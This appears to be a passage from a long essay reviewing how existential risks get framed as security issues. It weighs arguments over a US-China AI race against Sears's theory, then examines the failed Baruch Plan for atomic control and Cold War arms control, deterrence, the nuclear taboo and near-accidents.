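A realist would say that Sears reverses cause and effect. On this view, governments talk about national survival because they have dangerous rivals, and better rhetoric would not make those rivals less dangerous. Sears partly concedes this, since the distribution of power is one of his three conditions.

Sears's cases, however, don't fit a simple version of the realist view. All four successes came during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, and most of the failures came after it ended. If rivalry alone decided which narrative won, the pattern should be closer to the reverse. He could answer that the balance between the superpowers was fairly stable by 1968, whereas in 1946 only the United States had the bomb.

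How much the great powers had to give up explains the table at least as well. In the successful cases, they gave up little that they valued. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own nuclear weapons, states with nuclear weapons had less need of biological ones, and industry could replace CFCs. To succeed in the other cases, they would have had to give up nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, a good deal of farmland or a possible lead in AI.

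Scientists described the ozone hole and global warming in similar terms at about the same time, which makes the two useful to compare. *Second Only to Nuclear War* traces how climate scientists drew on Cold War themes that recalled human extinction, using language from the earlier debates over nuclear winter and the ozone layer. Their efforts culminated in a 1988 conference in Toronto that catalysed political action. But governments that had agreed to cut CFCs by half would not accept binding cuts in carbon dioxide. Since the language was so similar, the cost of the cuts probably explains most of the difference.

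Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation. They examined debates over atomic energy in the 1940s and climate from 1987 to 1992, and found that policymakers in a system of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or see them as permanent. A government that sees a danger this way will try to live with it rather than end it. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, the system encourages the framing that Sears blames, and changing a few leaders' minds would not be enough.

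Framing may still have an effect. Ministers have to act before they know how a new technology will help or hurt them, so they rely on someone's description of it. Framing probably matters most at that stage and much less once armies and industries have developed around the technology, a process *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes for nuclear weapons. But Sears's evidence cannot show how much framing matters, because he studied three cases in detail, and his three conditions would have eight possible combinations even if each could only be favourable or unfavourable.

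### Futerman's case against a national race

In 2024, Futerman used Sears's theory to criticise Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, essays that call for an American lead in AI. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner used "existential" seven times, but he clearly meant AI's danger to humanity only once. Three of the other uses were about an "existential race" with China.

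Counting words is a crude method, and an essay meant to persuade American officials will naturally mention their security. Futerman also acknowledges that Aschenbrenner may want American values to prevail for everyone's benefit. But the counts are consistent with what Aschenbrenner says openly. He worries most that China or another adversary will steal the key AI system just before an intelligence explosion, so in his account the danger comes mainly from the adversary.

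Futerman's best argument is against the plan to build a lead and then use it to work on safety. Officials would have to believe that national survival depends on being first in order to win the lead, then stop believing this when the technology became most powerful. A government that has organised itself for a race may also not notice that it has already won. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War it worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

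He also thinks a national race would crowd out more ordinary policies, such as technical standards, safety tests and legal duties on developers. Officials who believed the nation's survival was at stake would see these as a distraction.

Futerman prefers a moratorium or a single international project. He notes that in 1946 the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not promise to go without one until the Americans gave theirs up. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither rival would have to give up an advantage it already has. Governments could also come to believe that a race is unwinnable, because a country about to escape nuclear deterrence might provoke an attack. He hopes that a shared fear of AI could then take priority over national rivalries, much as the Cold War took priority over many regional ones.

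The Cold War comparison has two weaknesses. Regional rivals often restrained themselves because a superpower protected them and could punish them, but no state has that leverage over Washington and Beijing. The Cold War also gave each side a human enemy to unite against, which a campaign against a dangerous technology lacks.

In the exchange that followed, one reader agreed that a national race was not inevitable but thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about what to do. Another argued that security officials might be the only people able to persuade American Republicans to take AI risk seriously. This reader also asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a shared sense of danger was likely. Futerman replied that even then a national race would be among the worst options, given its record, and that Republicans care about other things too.

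A further reply concerned the more central question of how long alignment will take. Aschenbrenner believes that researchers could solve the alignment problem with perhaps six extra months at the critical stage. If he is right, a lead of a year or two would be enough and a national race might end well, but if alignment takes ten years, no plausible lead would be long enough. Sears's theory does not address which is true, so Futerman's argument is much stronger for people who already think alignment is hard.

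### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner helps create the race he claims to predict. Leicht made a similar argument in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025, a week after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Leicht uses "securitisation" in a more practical sense than the Copenhagen School. He means that decisions about AI move from companies and civilian agencies to the national security establishment. The Manhattan Project is at the most securitised end of his scale, and the internet is near the least securitised end.

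At the time, Leicht saw little movement along this scale. American military spending on AI was a tiny part of the defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

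Governments also had good reasons to stay out of AI development. Nobody would have built an atomic bomb without public money, but AI earns revenue and attracts private investors at every step. This counts against Futerman's expectation that a moratorium would be easier because the most advanced systems might be too expensive to build without a government project.

Leicht then asks why so many people predicted a government takeover anyway, and finds that several groups had something to gain from it:

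- Leading AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors.
- Companies that sell AI to the military could expect more contracts. Wang's company, Scale AI, had recently won one.
- Safety advocates could present their concerns in a form that Republicans would accept.
- Forecasters could use the prediction as shorthand for saying that AI was about to become very powerful.

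Other organisations then adjust to the future they hear about by hiring security experts and rewriting their proposals, and officials notice that everyone now discusses AI as a security matter. The British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the month before Leicht wrote.

People with a stake in a prediction may still be right, and Leicht admits that he may be wrong about how soon AI will matter to armies. If AI becomes militarily decisive, governments will get involved whatever anyone predicted. His argument is strongest for the period before that, when a prediction can change policy without new evidence about the technology.

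Leicht thinks the change would be hard to undo, because agencies keep their budgets and their secrets. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not having seen the classified systems, and could keep decisions about risk away from voters. He also expects a military race to encourage cutting corners on safety. He wants AI instead to remain a commercial technology under civilian law for longer and, unlike Futerman, does not ask anyone to declare an emergency on behalf of humanity.

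### Who would speak for humanity

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) argue that an emergency on behalf of humanity would carry its own dangers. In a response to Sears that is also called *Existential Security*, they fear that the strongest states could use "humanity" as cover for their own interests, and that a global security elite would carry out the protection.

Somebody has to decide what humanity is and what would save it. Colonial powers claimed to act for civilisation while classing some of the people they ruled as savages. Talk of a single endangered humanity can also hide that some countries create far more of the danger than others, and that some are far more exposed to it.

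Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is direct, like an army at the border, and the emergency can end when the army leaves. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. If governments may use emergency powers against anything that could someday contribute to a catastrophe, they can always find another reason to keep those powers. Bostrom's surveillance devices are the clearest example.

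They also doubt that the idea of security can simply be moved from the nation to the planet. The idea took its modern form in the 1940s, when governments began to speak of national security rather than war, and it still carries the habits of sovereign states, including secrecy and a division between "us" and "them". In the worst case, a government that declared the planet's security its goal would in effect be claiming to act as a world state.

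Sears saw some of this himself. Belfield quotes him asking who defines humanity "and for what ends?" and admitting that his own work had glossed over differences between people. His theory makes the problem more serious, because if the great powers decide whether humanity faces an emergency, and only states able to destroy humanity are great powers, then the governments that created most of the danger also decide when humanity needs protection from it.

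These are good reasons to limit emergency powers, but they are weaker objections to mutual restraint. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments restricted a few chemicals without having to monitor anyone's home. The danger Hobson and Corry describe is much greater when protection requires policing individuals than when it requires powerful states to give up weapons. A sensible way to test a government's claim to speak for humanity is to see whether it accepts limits on itself.

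### Survival as a justification

Considine questions whether survival should be the goal. Supporters of nuclear deterrence and supporters of disarmament both say they want survival, but disagree about how to achieve it. She thinks this shared assumption keeps them repeating the same argument. Nuclear states seek survival by threatening annihilation, so survival becomes a reason both to avoid a nuclear war and to fight one.

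Treaties contain the same justification. A country may leave the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", and the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons has a similar clause. Even a treaty written to protect humanity therefore lets a state decide to leave if it believes its own survival is in danger.

Considine argues that replacing the nation with humanity does not remove the difficulty, because people who think about a future apocalypse can overlook harm that has already happened. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. American tests in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958 released as much energy in total as exploding 1.6 Hiroshima bombs every day for twelve years, and islanders lost their homes or their health to them. Strategists still say that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki,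 which those islanders would dispute.

She is right about nuclear testing, and right that "survival" can excuse almost anything when nobody says what has to survive. It is less clear that people should therefore stop treating survival as a basic goal. People already harmed by nuclear testing would also die in a nuclear war, and they can seek compensation only if the world survives.

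## Could rivals agree before an arms race? Atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

Sears counted the attempt to put atomic weapons under international control as a failure. Nobody disputes that, but historians still disagree about why it failed. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and it offered to hand its atomic plants to an international authority and get rid of the bombs if certain conditions were met. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously considered giving it up.

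The best time to make the offer may already have passed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Roosevelt came away from their meeting mainly worried that Bohr might be a security risk. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

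In August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima bombing, Stalin began a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. In December he agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. By then the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working as fast as it could to build one.

### Why inspection would not be enough

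The American government needed a plan to put before the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the State Department, gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. After about seven weeks, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

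The consultants unanimously rejected their first and most obvious option, a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors. Most of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to produce a bomb, so a country could openly mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors under the ban. Inspectors would have to find out what its government intended to do with the material.

Inspection would take an enormous number of people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant of one type. Inspectors would have to check individual workers as well as instruments, and track where a country's scientists worked. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith, but less able inspectors might miss a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. The inspections would also offend the people being watched, including Americans.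 A government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would itself carry out every activity the report classed as dangerous. The authority would mine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and private companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and generate some atomic power.

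Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to discover where the ore was going, whereas if only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation. The consultants thought this could work because no chain reaction was possible without uranium, and rich deposits were known in relatively few places. The Authority's staff would also do interesting research, which would attract good scientists and keep them familiar with any new method a cheat might use.

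A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the system collapsed. Everyone would notice a seizure, and the other states would have some time to respond before the first bomb was ready. Deudney's later plan, in which states keep the means to rebuild their weapons, relies on a similar delay.

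The report assumed that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel, making it very hard to use in a bomb but still good for producing power. Other scientists soon criticised this assumption, as did General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, and denaturing did not work out. The consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to come from reactors that were safe to leave under national control. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run or closely guard those reactors too.

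The report also left the most sensitive question open. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the report set no date and did not say what should happen to the existing bombs. Acheson's committee worried that even the opening talks might give away too much. It estimated that the information needed to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.

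The plan dealt better with detecting violations than with the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors who can catch a state cheating may also learn how to attack it. That problem would have remained because the Authority's foreign staff would have worked at mines and plants throughout the Soviet Union.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. He kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

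In a speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch said the world had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that illegally possessed a bomb or interfered with the proposed international atomic authority. He insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over such punishment. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

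Critics, including Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered, because the only serious punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other powers could go to war without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could not easily compromise on it.

The order of steps mattered more. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn where the Soviet Union's uranium was and then abandon the process after giving up very little.

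Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress. In his view, Washington was asking the Soviets to give up both by disclosing this information before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

### Gromyko's reply

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that countries kept the agreement.

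| | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | An international authority, and a survey of uranium and thorium | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once control is working | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Punishment | International, and as immediate as possible | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
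| Veto | None in atomic matters | Stays in force |

Each government would have fared better under its own plan than under its rival's if the plan had taken effect and then broken down after a year. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have known where the Soviet mines were. Under Gromyko's, it would have destroyed its bombs while Soviet laboratories carried on in secret, although it would still have known how to make more.

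Neither side had much hope of agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. Historians think the Soviet Union did not expect anyone to accept Gromyko's plan either.

### From the vote to the Soviet test

The historian David Holloway traces the Soviet side of the talks in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that it looked as if Moscow opposed any verification. Two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved. But the inspection bodies would operate within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a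 veto.

At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued without much purpose, and in November 1948 Soviet delegates were still under instructions to treat proposed quotas for atomic production as useless without a ban on weapons.

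The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes while diplomats negotiated. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. One war plan had assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Bush and Conant had been nearly right, since the Soviet test came four years and one month after the first American one.

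### Would Stalin ever have agreed?

Many historians think that no American proposal could have succeeded. Craig, who wrote a history of the early atomic age with Sergey Radchenko in 2008, says that Stalin would never have accepted even the milder Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Under that plan, Stalin would have had to open Soviet territory to mostly Western officials and stop his own bomb project while the Americans kept their arsenal. He also expected the United States to run any international authority, regardless of its charter.

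The timing supports this view. Stalin started his programme ten months before Baruch's speech and did not slow it down for the talks. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Holloway reads the cables as a careful effort to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, an effort Stalin could make without believing that agreement was possible or even desirable.

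But Gromyko also said that Stalin refused because he understood Truman would not give up his bombs. If so, Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected from Washington, and nobody tested what he would have done if the Americans had disarmed earlier. This doubt does not overturn the main finding, since Stalin's dislike of foreign inspectors went well beyond atomic matters, but the record does not show that he would have refused every offer.

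### Did the Americans mean it?

Craig thinks the American offer was designed to fail. After a reporter revealed in February 1946 that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic project, Truman and his advisers decided the risk of Soviet cheating was too great. By Craig's account, they then chose Baruch to present the offer so that Moscow would be blamed for its failure. American officials knew about the Soviet bomb project, and Stalin was aware of this. Signing would have exposed his country to punishment that it could not veto.

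This describes the later negotiations better than it describes the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who wrote the report believed its plan could work. The government also had military reasons to be wary of disarming, even if it sincerely wanted international control. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, notes that the United States was rapidly demobilising its army and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would not be enough.

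### Who would go first?

Even if both governments had been sincere, they would still have had to decide who took the first risk. Five hidden bombs could decide a war if every other country had given up its own, though they may change little when another country has 10,000 warheads. So the Americans wanted proof before they disarmed.

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear providing that proof. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviets got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. American planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew little about where Soviet atomic facilities were. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given them much of this information.

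This best explains why the two governments proposed nearly opposite sequences. A fairer sequence was available, though, in which the United States stopped making bombs on the day the uranium survey began. *Pravda* attacked Baruch's plan for letting production continue, and Acheson's committee had deliberately left the stopping date open. A halt would have set the Americans back only slightly if the talks had soon collapsed, but it would not have protected them from a hidden Soviet bomb or protected Soviet plants from attack.

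### Politics at home

At the same time, Congress was arguing about whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy within the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe think this debate made international control a more partisan issue and used up the energy of the scientists who supported it. Much of the public also believed the Soviet Union needed a single "atomic secret" to build a bomb, so sharing any information looked reckless.

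Domestic politics explains Baruch's appointment and probably some of his rigidity. It explains the outcome less convincingly, because Stalin, who did not have to satisfy a legislature, was also reluctant to accept inspectors.

Overconfidence probably did more harm. Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Officials who expected a long monopoly thought they would lose a great deal by giving it up. Better forecasts might have made them more willing to bargain. But Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that greater alarm, combined with better intelligence, could also have made a preventive strike a realistic option.

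### Lessons from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. They also caution that this is one case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

The study is meant for people thinking about other powerful technologies, including AI, and some of its lessons are more hopeful. After a frightening invention, a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy, and even hard-headed officials may support it. Secretary of State James Byrnes came to support cooperation after he found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with Moscow. But such support can disappear quickly. Baruch and his team wanted international control only if it required no substantial American compromise, and they lost interest when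 they could not get those terms. Technical experts can shape a plan, as Oppenheimer did, but he had little influence afterwards because he had made such a poor impression on Truman.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov look for a deeper cause in how governments think about time. The warning that atomic weapons could end humanity implies that humanity's time may be limited. They argue that sovereign states depend on the assumption that the future is open-ended, so the warning also challenges the system of states. In their view, this challenge pushed policymakers in the 1940s towards treating the weapons as permanent.

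This fits how readily both governments settled into building arsenals, but short time horizons are a simpler explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policymakers were not looking more than about a decade ahead. An official who thinks only about the next ten years will behave much like one who thinks the danger can be managed forever.

### What the case means for the four views

Realists can explain most of what happened. Each government asked what would happen if the other cheated, and each chose to have its own bomb. The case is less encouraging for the policy of staying ahead, because the United States had a monopoly and could not use it to get the Soviet Union to accept a safety regime.

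The failure is also roughly what institutionalists would expect, because cheating was hard to detect and a single successful violation could have changed everything that followed. Both plans required nearly complete trust at the start, so their failure provides little evidence about whether rivals can agree on smaller steps, as the superpowers later did.

For one-worldists, the Joint Chiefs' demand for near certainty supports the claim that only a very strong authority could persuade states to disarm, but it also shows why rivals would not create one. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was meant to avoid this dilemma by giving an authority power over one dangerous industry and leaving everything else to states. Nobody tried it, so its failure to win acceptance is not evidence that it would have failed in practice.

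Sears's theory is harder to reconcile with the public record. Baruch spoke of the destruction of the world, and Gromyko's draft called violations a crime against humanity. Both governments appealed to human survival while proposing terms that protected their own position. Sears could reply that leaders' private beliefs matter more, and the cables do show Soviet leaders concentrating on tactics. But leaders who simply feared each other would have behaved the same way.

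A different Soviet leader is the change most likely to have altered the result. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. An agreement would still have required them to accept foreign inspectors and Washington to accept some uncertainty. An early halt to bomb production was the most promising change that the American government could have made itself. It would probably not have won Stalin over, but his response would have shown whether he objected to the order of the steps or to international control itself.

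## Deterrence, arms control or luck? Nuclear weapons since 1949

Without an agreement, both countries built bombs as fast as they could. By 1962 the United States had about 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union more than 3,000. No government has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since 1945. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably came closest to causing such an attack, and historians now have documents and memoirs from both sides.

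### The Cuban crisis

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect its communist government from an American invasion and to bring more American cities within range. The United States already had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October. Many of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles.

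Two days later the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and missiles, went to its highest state of alert short of war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this made Khrushchev think that the United States was preparing to attack the Soviet Union itself, and he softened his position. The alert seems to have worked as a deterrent, but it could have had the opposite effect, because a leader who expects an attack may decide to strike first.

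On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. He also agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey, but not as part of a public exchange (Unredacted, *Document Friday*, 2010). The United States made this concession even though it had at least seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which supports Jervis's claim that extra warheads bring little political benefit.

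### What the leaders did not control

Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid a war by 27 October, but events that day could have started one anyway.

Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had agreed a few days earlier to bomb any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy did not order the strike.

Another U-2, flown by Charles Maultsby, got lost near the North Pole and strayed over the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *Missing over the Soviet Union* (2008) reports that it was there for an hour and a quarter before the Air Force told either Kennedy or his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to HistoryNet, McNamara learned of the flight 101 minutes after it entered Soviet airspace, when the plane had already left. Kennedy responded that "there's always some sonofabitch who doesn't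 get the word". The fighters that took off from Alaska to protect the U-2 carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

The third incident happened at sea, and the US government did not learn of it for decades. American ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, when it surfaced that night to charge its batteries. National Security Archive (2022) published an account by Vasily Arkhipov, an officer senior enough to restrain the captain, Valentin Savitsky. Arkhipov describes American planes passing 20 or 30 metres overhead, dazzling searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire around the submarine. According to other submariners, Savitsky thought the war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below at once because a signaller was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking,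 and calmed him down.

The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. Arkhipov spoke about it publicly only once, 35 years later, and did not say that Savitsky had wanted to use a nuclear weapon. The men who did say so were not with Savitsky on the conning tower. A report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 mentions no such incident, but they had good reason to hide it. Savitsky was probably frightened and close to diving with a nuclear weapon on board, believing he was under attack. It is much less certain how close he came to firing it.

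An American invasion would also have been dangerous because Soviet troops in Cuba had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear warheads. Kennedy's military chiefs were pressing for an invasion without knowing about these warheads.

### The first agreements

After the crisis Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they might now make real progress on disarmament. They began by speeding up communication. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev had broadcast his final answer on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline".

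In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but these can look like small earthquakes, and telling the two apart might require a visit to the site. Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year, and Washington wanted at least seven. Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as potential spies, the problem that Coe and Vaynman later described. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers kept testing underground and carried out most of their tests after signing it.

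Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. They aim to notice in time if a country diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, but this is hard at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing without showing up in the accounts. Inspectors also used to concentrate on sites that governments had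 declared, and in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret programme while they visited its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a system of this kind in 1946, but the system has worked better than the report's reasoning suggested. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Part of the reason the number is so low is that most members have not wanted a bomb enough to cheat. American protection and pressure also helped, for example in South Korea and Taiwan, so the treaty is only part of the explanation.

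### Limits on missiles

In 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements. One restricted each side's missile defences to two sites, later reduced to one. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the United States was already fitting several to each. A force of 1,000 missiles could therefore go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement, and both arsenals grew through the 1970s.

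The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Satellite monitoring worked fairly well for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the treaty on missile defence, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The United States left that treaty in 2002 because it wanted wider defences.

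The 1987 treaty went further. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, made short-notice visits to bases and stayed outside a missile factory in each country for 13 years. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

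| Agreement | Main American gain | Main Soviet gain | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Faster messages in a crisis | The same | Regular test messages |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Less fallout, and limits it could check from a distance | Less fallout, without foreign inspectors | Air samples, seismometers and satellites |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | Fewer new nuclear states | The same, above all no West German bomb | International inspectors in states without nuclear weapons |
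| Missile limits, 1972 | A halt to the growth in Soviet launchers | Recognition as an equal, and no costly race in missile defence | Satellites |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Removal of missiles aimed at its allies | Removal of missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes | Inspectors at bases and factories |

These agreements limited only what both governments were willing to limit, so it is hard to credit them with keeping the peace. The world's arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Large cuts came only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, which suggests that treaties were partly a result of better relations rather than their cause. The early agreements still had some value of their own. The superpowers signed them while they were still rivals, and the hotline and the satellite rules made it less likely that one would misread the other.

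### Did deterrence keep the peace?

The case for deterrence is that the superpowers had many reasons to fight but never openly did. The Cuban missile crisis supports this case, since both leaders backed down once they saw that it could lead to nuclear war.

The long peace is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), the political scientist Matthew Rendall notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in modern times, so their absence since 1945 could be chance. If such wars came at random at that rate, an 80-year period would have about a one in five chance of passing without one. Deterrence may still have helped prevent war, but the gap alone cannot prove that it did.

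Nuclear weapons have not prevented all fighting between countries that have them. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. The episode could be cited in favor of deterrence because both sides showed restraint, or against it because India attacked the bases at all.

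Deterrence also does not easily explain why states have not used nuclear weapons against countries that could not retaliate with their own. The United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq, even though it lost in Vietnam and only reached a stalemate in Korea.

### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a norm. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she traces how American officials came to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, so that using them first became almost unthinkable. Few officials thought this way in 1945. During the Korean War, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that a taboo surrounded the weapons and wanted to get rid of it. By the 1991 war against Iraq, American leaders hardly considered them a real option. Dulles's complaint is good evidence of the norm because he found it inconvenient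 and had no reason to invent it.

Officials also had practical reasons for restraint. During the Korean War they worried about how allies would react, a shortage of suitable targets and keeping enough bombs to defend Europe. Some scholars therefore prefer to call non-use a tradition, which leaders keep because breaking it would set a bad precedent.

The public may not share the taboo. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent approved of the strike. People may answer a survey more casually than they would advise a president, but the result suggests that public revulsion alone would probably not stop a nuclear strike. A norm against choosing to use nuclear weapons also offers little protection in a false alarm,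 when a leader believes the enemy has already used them.

### Accidents and luck

Sagan's main work is on accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he searched American military records and found many more than he had expected. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

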